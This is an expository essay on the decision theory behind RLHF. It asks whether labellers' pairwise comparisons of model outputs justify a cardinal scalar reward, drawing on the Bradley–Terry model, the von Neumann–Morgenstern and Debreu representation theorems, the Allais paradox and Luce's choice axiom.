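# Whether comparisons of model outputs justify a single scalar reward

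## How comparisons of text become a reward, and what kinds of number there are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. A language model takes in one text, the prompt, and returns another, the response. Labellers read two or more responses to the same prompt and record which they think is better. Another language model can also do the labelling. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on those records. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers then adjust the language model until it tends to write responses with high rewards.

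OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and it is now a standard part of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. RLHF is used for qualities that a program cannot easily check, such as tone and style.

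Economists have long asked when numbers can represent a person's preferences, and how much of the apparent information in those numbers reflects the preferences. This matters in practice here because training does arithmetic on the rewards.

### From a comparison to a reward model

In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can't mark either poem right or wrong, as they could an answer to "Who is president?", but can still say which is better. That judgment is one comparison, in which x is the request and y₁ and y₂ are the two poems.

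In a footnote to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) explain why they asked people to compare outputs rather than score them. In their first experiments, people found it hard to make consistent, fine-grained distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The reward model therefore has to reconstruct from comparisons the sort of number that people could not reliably supply.

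Developers collect comparisons in batches to save reading time. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four responses. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and used 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Some interfaces also let labellers rate how much better a response is, but according to Lambert the most common practice is to discard that rating and keep only which response won. Each record is then a triple of the prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻.

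To get from such triples to numbers, developers need a formula linking rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks one item over another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two. A poem of strength 3 beats a poem of strength 1 three times out of four. If the strength is written as exp(r), the formula becomes

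P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The log odds of preferring one response to another equal the first response's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives it 99%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all comparisons of the logistic loss

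loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the network gives both poems the same reward, the loss on that comparison is 0.69. The loss drops to 0.31 if the network scores the chosen poem higher by 1, and rises to 1.31 if it scores the rejected poem higher by 1. Each training step widens the gap in favour of the chosen response, by a lot where the network had the order wrong and by very little where it already scored the chosen response well above the rejected one.

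The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 50 to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shift the rewards so that responses written by their labellers average zero. Ziegler and colleagues also fix the spread, by rescaling the rewards to a variance of 1.

### From the reward to a policy

A language model is, for this purpose, a policy: a rule π that gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood after imitating good examples, and looks for the policy that maximises

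average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from the new policy. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty keeps the responses varied and keeps the policy producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is still valid. In their style experiments, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, because labellers had been asked to judge only style.

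This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, dividing the objective by β and collecting terms turns it into

log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_opt), where π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π_opt, which is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β). Training only approximates this policy, by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the network to make high-scoring responses more likely.

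The formula multiplies the reference policy's odds of y₁ against y₂ by exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β). If the better poem's reward is higher by 2, its odds against the other poem grow by a factor of about 7 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.5. The size of the reward gap therefore matters, as well as its sign.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), then substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The Z(x) term cancels because it is the same for both responses, leaving a logistic loss that developers can apply directly to the policy. Choices are still linked to reward differences in the same way, with β times the log ratio of probabilities as the reward. Many variants have followed.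 Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, compare seven methods and list Bradley–Terry as the preference model in four of them.

### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order in which the runners finished, but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. Any other labels in the same order would carry the same information.

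When numbers record only an order, comparisons of their totals or averages can depend on which numbers were chosen. Suppose one team's two runners finish first and fourth, and another team's finish second and third. If the organisers award 10, 6, 4 and 3 points for the four places, the first team wins 13 to 10. If they award 10, 9, 8 and 1, it loses 11 to 17. Both sets of points match the order of finish, and that order gives no reason to pick one set over the other.

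Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 in Fahrenheit, and on both scales the second rise is twice the first. A town with one day at 10 °C and one at 40 °C is also warmer on average than a town with two days at 20 °C, whichever scale one uses (25 against 20 in Celsius, 77 against 68 in Fahrenheit). On a scale of this kind, called a cardinal or interval scale, the zero and the unit are free choices, and together they determine every other number. Ratios of differences are meaningful on such a scale but ratios of readings are not, so 40 °C is not "twice as hot" as 20 °C.

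### What a representation theorem delivers

A representation theorem connects preferences to a numerical scale. Its existence part states conditions under which numbers can describe a person's preferences. Its uniqueness part states which other numbers would describe them equally well, and so which features of the numbers are meaningful. A claim about the numbers is a claim about the person only if it stays true under every change of scale that the uniqueness part permits.

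In the simplest case, a person has preferences over a finite set of options, where a ≿ b means "a is at least as good as b". The preferences are complete if, for any two options, a ≿ b or b ≿ a, or both when the person is indifferent. They are transitive if a ≿ c whenever a ≿ b and b ≿ c. If both conditions hold, there is a function u, called a utility, such that u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when a ≿ b.

The proof defines u(a) as the number of options that a is at least as good as, including a itself. If a ≿ b, then by transitivity a is at least as good as everything that b is at least as good as, so u(a) ≥ u(b). If a ≿ b fails, completeness gives b ≿ a, so every option counted for a is also counted for b. Option b itself is counted for b but not for a, so u(b) > u(a). For example, four poems with one clear winner, two tied in the middle and one clear loser get the utilities 4, 3, 3 and 1.

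The conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The relation "greater than or equal to" among numbers is complete and transitive, so a person whose preferences lack either property has no utility in this sense.

The function u is not unique, because any increasing transformation of it describes the same preferences. The poems could just as well have the values 100, 3, 3 and −50. The theorem therefore gives only an ordinal scale, which ranks the poems but doesn't determine whether the gap between the worst poem and the middle two is larger or smaller than the gap between the middle two and the best.

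The restriction to finite sets is a minor limitation for language models. A model builds its responses from a fixed vocabulary and up to some maximum length, so the set of possible responses is very large but finite.

### The number in the labels and the number in the training

Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks responses. For example, a developer can generate twenty responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Any increasing transformation of the reward would select the same response.

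Policy training depends on more than the ranking of responses. Multiplying all rewards and β by 3 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as does adding a constant to all rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the constant may even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the predicted choices or the optimal policy. But stretching the top of the scale and compressing the bottom generally changes the policy, even if the ranking stays the same. Within a prompt, the reward therefore works like a temperature scale, where the zero and the unit are arbitrary but the relative sizes of differences matter.

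Two rewards that rank all responses identically can train very different models. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Suppose labellers would prefer one response to a reference response 99% of the time, and another response to the same prompt 99.9% of the time. With the raw Bradley–Terry reward and a penalty weight of 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10. Wang and colleagues propose another reward, the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference response, which preserves the ranking. With that reward, the factor is about 1.01. They argue that if the reference response is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses, and that Bradley–Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities". Their transformation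 assumes that the goal is to produce responses that beat the reference, so it does not settle which scale is right in general.

A single label, by contrast, is ordinal. It records that one poem beat another, but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) starts from this mismatch and adds that preference datasets typically hold only one comparison for any given pair of responses. When a pair stands alone with one label, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so no finite gap minimises it. The finite gaps in a trained reward model must therefore come from conflicting labels on similar texts, interpreted through the Bradley–Terry formula and its assumption about noise in people's choices, and from how the network generalises.

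Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in theory gives designers "license" to build scalar rewards, though he doubts that its assumptions hold in RLHF. The theorem derives a cardinal scale from preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with given probabilities. Labellers ordinarily compare finished texts instead. Training uses a cardinal reward, but each label only ranks the texts compared. This raises the question of what would have to be true of labellers, or what else developers would have to ask them, for the comparisons to justify the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

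## Lotteries: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the data it needs

The best-known answer is the theorem von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert calls it "the result RLHF leans on to justify fitting a scalar reward". The full argument for the "license" he mentions in the book is as follows.

1. A labeller has preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are responses, and those preferences satisfy four axioms.
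2. Anyone with such preferences has a utility function whose expected value ranks all the lotteries, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.
3. A reward model trained on the labeller's comparisons recovers that function, apart from the zero and unit.
4. A policy is a lottery over responses, and training looks for the policy with the highest average reward.
5. Training therefore looks for the policy that the labeller would most prefer.

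Step 2 is the theorem itself, which is secure. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains computer-checked proofs of it. Lambert's doubts concern step 1. He thinks essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can become intransitive when the choice is complex, and have many dimensions that a reward reduces to one number.

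These doubts are not equally serious. A labeller who cares about accuracy, tone and length can still have a single utility function if she is willing to trade one quality against another. If her preferences drift, a utility function describes her only at one time. Framing is a bigger problem, because she may give different answers about the same two texts depending on how the question is presented. But step 3 would fail even for a labeller with stable and consistent preferences, because her comparisons don't include gambles.

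### The four axioms

Write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B can be responses or lotteries themselves, and a single response counts as a lottery that yields it with probability 1. The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to all lotteries. They ask for more than before, since the labeller must also be able to rank every gamble on the responses, and there are infinitely many. The other two axioms are:

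- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence: for any lotteries A, B and C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.

Continuity requires that, for any option ranked between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle option. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates independence with two coins that have the same weighting. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple coin, however the coins are weighted, because the prizes differ only on heads.

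### Building a utility from gambles

The proof of the theorem also provides a way to measure utility. In a finite set of responses to one prompt, the worst gets a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any other response y is the probability p at which the labeller is indifferent between getting y for certain and a gamble that yields the best response with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists, and independence guarantees that there is only one, because it makes a higher chance of the best response always preferable. Decision theorists call the question used to find p a standard gamble.

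Suppose the labeller is indifferent between a middling response for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of an excellent response and a 20% chance of a bad one. If the bad response has utility 0 and the excellent one has utility 1, the middling response has utility 0.8. Suppose a policy gives the middling response 50% of the time, the excellent one 30% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. By independence, the labeller is indifferent to replacing the middling response in this policy with the gamble. After the replacement, the chance of an excellent response is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, which is also the policy's expected utility. Any lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best response, equal to its expected utility, so the labeller ranks lotteries by expected utility.

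The uniqueness result takes one more line. Let v be any other function whose expected value ranks the lotteries correctly. Since the labeller is indifferent between y and its gamble, v must give both the same value:

v(y) = p · v(best) + (1 − p) · v(worst) = v(worst) + [v(best) − v(worst)] · u(y).

So v differs from u only in its zero and unit. This is the cardinal scale that policy training requires. Squaring the utilities, for example, would keep the order of the responses but make the break-even chance for the middling one 64%, which contradicts what the labeller said.

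### What the labels leave out

Whitfill and Slocum treat a preference between two responses as a preference between two lotteries with one possible outcome each. With three responses, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the responses. If the labeller satisfies the axioms, the lotteries she finds equally good lie on straight, parallel lines across the triangle. Ordinary labels give the order of the corners, which is consistent with a wide range of slopes for these lines.

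Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for the right dose of a children's medicine. A bad response gives a wrong dose, a middling one says to ask a pharmacist, and an excellent one gives the correct dose and explains how to measure it. Labellers rank excellent above middling and middling above bad. Utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 for the bad, middling and excellent responses fit those labels, and so do 0, 0.2 and 1.

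A policy that gives the best or the worst response with equal probability has an expected utility of 0.5 under both sets of numbers. A policy that always gives the middling response has a utility of 0.8 under the first set and 0.2 under the second, so it ranks above the mix in the first and below it in the second. Most parents would presumably prefer the middling policy, as the first set implies. If the request were for a joke, and the responses were a dull one, a passable one and a very funny one, the second set would be at least as plausible, even though the labels would be the same.

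More labels of this kind don't help, since a consistent labeller would only repeat the order. Conflicting labels might carry more information, but only under an assumption about noise that doesn't follow from the four axioms.

Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no algorithm can always select the most preferred model from every set of feasible models, however many ordinal comparisons it receives. They assume preferences that satisfy all four axioms, so the failure comes entirely from the data. In the medicine example, for instance, if "always middling" and the even mix are the only feasible policies, an algorithm that sees only the labels has to pick the same one for both sets of utilities, and it will be wrong for one of them.

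### Which uses need more than order

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, avoids this problem because it uses only their order. Deciding whether twenty samples are worth generating takes more than the order, since it depends on how much better the winner is. Unconstrained maximisation also avoids the problem. If training could choose any distribution of responses for each prompt separately, it would put all the probability on the excellent response under either set of numbers. No mixture can beat the best single response, so there is no need to compare mixtures.

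Training with a KL penalty does have to weigh them. Whitfill and Slocum note that the penalty is equivalent to a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, and "always excellent" may lie beyond that limit. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, and the penalty weight β is 0.25. With utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1, the optimal policy gives the bad, middling and excellent responses probabilities of about 1%, 31% and 68%. With utilities of 0, 0.2 and 1, the probabilities are about 2%, 4% and 94%. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that when two utility functions share only their order, as here, the two fine-tuned policies still rank the responses by probability in the same order if the reference policy already makes better responses more probable.

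The other complication is that one network with limited capacity answers all prompts, so a change that improves some answers can worsen others. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) construct a deliberately crude case in which a model cannot tell three queries apart, so it must use one strategy for all three. Strategy A gives the best answer to two queries and the worst to the third. Strategy B does the reverse, and strategy C comes second every time. Suppose A's answers are worth 1, 1 and 0, and C's are worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Then C is better, with a total of 2.3 against 2. If C's answers are worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 instead, every comparison has the same result, but A is now better by 2 to 1.3. Zhao and colleagues equate standard RLHF with a voting rule that awards points by rank, and that rule selects A in both cases.

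They also prove that for every pretrained model and every training algorithm, even with unlimited comparisons and no labelling errors, there is some utility function for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available strategies. This shows that collecting more comparisons isn't always enough, but because the bound is a worst case, it doesn't measure how much ordinary training loses.

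### Continuity and catastrophic answers

Suppose the bad response in the medicine example recommends a lethal dose. A parent might refuse any chance of this, however small, when the alternative is the middling response, a referral to a pharmacist. That preference violates continuity, because no gamble between the excellent response and the lethal one is as good as the referral. No finite utility for the lethal response can represent this preference, since the gamble would have a higher expected utility than the referral once the probability of the lethal response was small enough.

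Taken literally, though, the attitude would rule out nearly all language models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the usual sampling rule gives every token, the unit of text a model produces, a probability above zero. Unless developers cut off the unlikely tokens, every response is possible, including the lethal one. The parent then has to compare small chances. Someone who always prefers the smaller chance of a lethal answer, however much worse the model is in other respects, still violates continuity and needs a priority ranking instead of a single number. Someone who would accept a chance of up to one in a million has an ordinary utility function with one extreme value. If the excellent response is worth 1 and the middling one 0.8, the lethal response is worth −199,999.

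No finite set of questions can tell these two people apart for certain, since a person who refuses a risk of one in a million might accept one in a billion. Andrews (2026) observes more generally, in *Revealed Rationality*, that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options. For reward modelling, the size of the number is a more practical worry than the axiom. A label records that the lethal response lost to the referral, just as it would if the losing response merely had a clumsy sentence, so it doesn't indicate a gap of 200,000.

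### Independence, variety and the Allais paradox

A child who asks for a bedtime story every night may like stories A and B equally and still want some of each. The independence axiom rules out this preference between lotteries over stories. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must also be indifferent between B and an even mix of the two, because mixing each option with B preserves her indifference. A reward for single responses has the same limitation, because if A and B have equal rewards, every mixture of them has that same expected reward.

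A term that depends on the whole policy can favour variety, and the KL penalty does so when the reference policy is varied. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective and prove that penalties of this general type can express goals that ordinary rewards cannot.

One can also defend the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. Over a week the child hears a sequence of seven stories, and a utility function on sequences can rank a varied week above a monotonous one without violating independence. This kind of defence can be too easy, since enough redescription would make any pattern of choice fit the axiom. It seems fair here because the child really does hear the whole sequence. But labellers would then have to compare whole weeks of stories, and it would be a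 mistake to fit a reward for one story at a time.

Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences by adding a fifth axiom, which concerns how much an early event scales down preferences about what follows. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they match an expected, possibly discounted, sum of step-by-step rewards. This gives exact conditions for the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes.

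The best-known evidence against independence is that many people choose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, yet many of the same people choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options, so independence requires the same answer both times. This is one form of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) also preserves independence in this case by expanding each outcome to include what the person would have received from the option they turned down.

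Economists still argue about how strong this evidence is. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a count in which 78% of 143 studies fit the pattern, but explains that the usual test is biased against expected utility when people's choices are partly random. Independence may not be the axiom at fault. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes an analysis by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which people who choose this way lack a complete ordering but do not violate independence.

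### Whole models and questions about lotteries

A policy is a lottery, so people who compare whole models are comparing lotteries. Someone who tries two chatbots for a month and then pays for one has expressed the kind of preference the theorem needs. Whitfill and Slocum start from such preferences over models and derive preferences between responses by considering two models that differ only on one prompt.

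Each of these choices yields very little information. A subscription reveals one preference between two enormous lotteries over whichever prompts the person tried, and the person saw only samples from them, not the probabilities. Websites where visitors vote on the answers of two models collect far more data, but each vote again compares two finished texts. If "always middling" is compared with the even mix this way, it wins whenever the mix produces a bad response and loses whenever the mix produces an excellent one, so it gets 50% of the votes whether the middling response has a utility of 0.8 or 0.2.

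Developers could ask labellers about lotteries directly, for example whether they would prefer an assistant that always gives the middling response or one that gives the excellent response half the time and the bad one otherwise. If a labeller prefers the middling response, its utility is above 0.5, and the next question can use a 75% chance of the excellent response. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers locate the utility to within 0.01.

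Even a coin toss is enough to compare two gaps. As Bowling and colleagues show, the statement u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D) rearranges to

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C).

A person who is indifferent between an even mix of A and D and an even mix of B and C therefore regards the gap between A and B as equal to the gap between C and D. If A is the excellent response, D the bad one, and B and C are both the middling one, this comparison tests whether the gap between excellent and middling equals the gap between middling and bad, which could not be determined from the ordinary labels.

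Such questions are still comparisons, so labellers do not have to give absolute scores, which Ziegler and colleagues found people could not do reliably. Each response would take more time, and labellers would have to take the stated probabilities seriously. The standard gamble also compares a certain outcome with a risky one. The Allais pattern appears in such comparisons, so the standard gamble may overstate the value of middling responses. This bias should be smaller in questions that compare one coin toss with another.

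### Language models as labellers

When a language model does the labelling, the axioms become claims about that model, and researchers can cheaply ask it thousands of lottery questions. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested all four axioms on small open models. The continuity test offered $20 for certain against a gamble between $30 and $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in five-point steps, and checked whether the model switched to the gamble only once. The independence test mixed a third lottery into both options and checked whether the choice stayed the same. Models that reason before they answer complied more often. However, the prompts for these two tests instructed the model to maximise its monetary gain. The tests therefore measured how well the model pursued a goal the researchers had supplied, and a model could pass without any settled preferences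 of its own.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the theorem's conclusion in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between descriptions of possible events, and fitted a utility to each event from how often it was chosen. They did the same for lotteries over the events, then compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in larger models. This also held for some lotteries without stated probabilities, such as one party winning an election with several possible candidates.

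That finding is more interesting than high accuracy at predicting a model's choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities fitted to the choices of seven recent models predicted 94.4% of their remaining choices between outcomes. But predicting which outcome wins uses only the order of the utilities, so any increasing transformation of them would predict equally well. Mazeika and colleagues' comparison also tests the gaps between utilities, and it suggests that in large models, the scale inferred from choice frequencies roughly agrees with the scale implied by gambles.

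Buchanan and Foster's results on stability suggest the opposite. They gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios with stated average returns and risks. Their axioms include "completeness" and "independence", but not in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense. Completeness means that the model picks one of the options offered, and independence means that adding a clearly inferior third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. None of the models fully satisfied independence, with scores ranging from 0.12 to 0.92 out of 1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. This makes a model poorly suited to labelling the size of the gaps between options.

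All twelve models were averse to risk, but their estimated risk aversion varied by a factor of nearly four. Two of them could agree on every comparison between sure outcomes and still disagree about whether "always middling" is better than the even mix. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to adopt a risk attitude they had chosen in advance. A developer could do the same to a labelling model, whose answers about lotteries would then reflect the developer's decision.

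None of these studies used lotteries over responses to a prompt, which a labelling model would have to judge, and most of the models they tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Satisfying the axioms would also not be enough, because, as Andrews stresses, a model can satisfy all of them and still have a terrible utility function.

### Does this utility measure strength of preference?

Even if labellers answered every lottery question and their answers satisfied the axioms, the resulting utilities would represent only their preferences between lotteries. If bad is set at 0 and excellent at 1, a utility of 0.8 for the middling response does not mean that the step from bad to middling is four times as large an improvement as the step from middling to excellent. Economists have disputed readings of this kind since soon after the theorem appeared.

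Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility has little in common, beyond the name, with the older idea of a measurable quantity of satisfaction. Their utility summarises choices between gambles, which depend on a person's attitude to risk as well as on how much they like each outcome. A labeller might think the middling response exactly halfway between the other two in quality, and still demand an 80% chance of the excellent one before she would give up the middling one for a gamble. William Baumol argued in a 1958 article, "The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal", that the numbers are cardinal in the mathematical sense but are meant only to predict how a person ranks lotteries.

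Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, raised a related objection to John Harsanyi's use of these utilities in an argument for utilitarianism. The theorem shows that expected utility can represent a person's preferences, but other representations exist. For example, raising the expected utility of every lottery to the fourth power keeps larger numbers larger, so the ranking of lotteries doesn't change. But the bad, middling and excellent responses now score 0, 0.41 and 1, and the step from middling to excellent has become the larger one. Expected utility is more convenient because the score of a lottery is the average of the scores of its outcomes. Sen and Weymark argue that this convenience is not evidence of how much better one outcome is than another.

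For a single labeller and a single prompt, the dispute makes no difference to training, because the aim is to find the best lottery and both ways of scoring rank the lotteries identically. The dispute matters once a policy serves many people. An even mix of excellent and bad responses is a gamble for each user, but over a million users it produces about half a million bad answers, with almost no uncertainty about the total. A labeller's 0.8 may reflect her dislike of facing that gamble herself. A developer who wants to know how much good the policy does across all users may have reason to leave that dislike out, but the labeller's answers about lotteries give no way to separate it from her view of the responses.

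## Choice frequencies as a source of cardinal utility

Developers already have some information about the size of the gaps between outputs, even without lotteries, because labellers hesitate, change their minds and disagree with one another more over some pairs than others. If one poem beats a second 95% of the time and a third only 55% of the time, the second seems to be further behind. Using these choice frequencies is the strongest reply to the objection that labels leave out gambles, and this approach has its own representation theorem. The economist Gerard Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (reissued in 2013) covers both choice between random options, such as lotteries, and choice that is itself random.

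### Debreu's theorem

Since Gustav Fechner's work in the nineteenth century, psychologists have used frequencies to build scales of sensation. If listeners notice the difference between two sounds as often as the difference between two others, the psychologist counts the two differences in loudness as equal. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, apply the idea to preference. Let P(A, B) be the probability that a person who has to choose between A and B chooses A. A utility function in their sense is a function u for which

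P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D).

Debreu worked out when such a function exists in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). His conditions, as Dagsvik (2006) restates them in *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty*, are:

- Balance: P(A, B) + P(B, A) = 1.
- The quadruple condition: P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when P(A, C) ≥ P(B, D).
- Solvability: if P(A, B) ≥ p ≥ P(A, C), there is some option D for which P(A, D) = p.

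The quadruple condition is easier to understand in terms of utilities. The inequality u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D) rearranges to u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D). So if a larger utility gap always means a higher choice frequency, A is chosen over B at least as often as C is chosen over D exactly when A is chosen over C at least as often as B is chosen over D. Solvability is a structural condition that requires enough options to produce every intermediate choice frequency.

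The theorem states that the three conditions hold if and only if

P(A, B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

for some utility function u and some continuous, increasing curve F that runs between 0 and 1, with F(x) + F(−x) = 1. Any other utility function that fits the same frequencies differs from u only in its zero and unit. So choices between sure things can yield a cardinal scale, just as choices between gambles can.

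The conditions also suggest a way to measure utility. If the worst response is assigned a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, then a response that beats the worst exactly as often as the best beats it has a utility of 0.5, because the two utility gaps must be equal. The midpoint between that response and the best has a utility of 0.75, and so on. But a finite set of responses can't contain a midpoint for every pair, so solvability can hold only approximately for text.

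### An early experiment

Davidson and Marschak tested the theory on 17 Stanford students, who chose between wagers for small sums of money. In a pilot study, they had offered the same pairs repeatedly to estimate frequencies. People almost always repeated their first answer, apparently because they remembered it, so nearly every estimate would have been 0 or 1. No student therefore saw the same pair twice in the main experiment.

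Davidson and Marschak had only one choice per pair and could not estimate frequencies, so they tested a consequence of the theory called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. People who satisfy this condition should produce few cycles, in which they choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Under an assumption about how the probabilities are spread, Davidson and Marschak calculated that 13.75% of triples should be cycles if strong transitivity holds, and 25% if the probabilities follow no pattern. Each student answered 76 triples, so strong transitivity predicts 10.45 cycles per student. The students averaged 10.4, and they averaged 10.7 in another 76 triples that used even-chance wagers to compare utility gaps.

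The match is impressive, but the test is lenient because Davidson and Marschak didn't test the quadruple condition itself and the rival hypothesis was close to choosing at random. The share of cycles fell from 13.4% in the first session to 7.4% in the third. The students presumably became more practised, and it would be odd to conclude that their preferences had become stronger. A labeller who becomes more consistent with experience would raise the same problem, since a method that estimates utility from consistency would find larger utility gaps between the same responses.

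The pilot study also bears on reward models. A labeller who sees the same two poems again may remember her answer, and preference datasets typically hold one label per pair, so most of the variation in them comes from different people judging different texts. Suppose three quarters of labellers always choose A and the rest always choose B. The frequency of A is 75%, as it would be for a single person who wavered and chose A three times in four, although none of these labellers wavered. The frequency also does not measure how strongly any of them prefers their choice. Debreu's theorem would then describe a scale for the group, which need not match any member's utility.

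### Luce's axiom and the logistic curve

Debreu's theorem doesn't specify the curve F, and tracing it requires a rich set of options. The Bradley–Terry model fixes F in advance as the logistic function σ, so a single choice frequency determines the utility gap between two options. The amount of noise in people's choices then sets the unit, and only an additive constant remains undetermined, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

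The psychologist R. Duncan Luce provided one justification for this form in 1959. His choice axiom concerns a person who picks one option from a set, and requires that the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is in the set. Let s(y) be the probability that a labeller picks response y out of all the available responses, and suppose none of these probabilities is zero. By the axiom, the odds of A against B in a direct comparison are also s(A) to s(B). Hence

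P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with s as the strength. The axiom applies directly to data like that of Ziegler and colleagues, whose labellers picked the best of four responses.

The axiom can fail when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a labeller is equally likely to pick a rhyming poem or one in free verse, and someone adds a copy of the rhyming poem with one comma moved. Under the axiom, the odds between the free verse and the original rhyming poem stay even, so if the copy is as good as the original, each poem should get a third of the choices. In practice, the free verse would probably keep about half, and the two rhyming versions would share the rest. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem. It matters here because responses sampled from one language model can be nearly identical.

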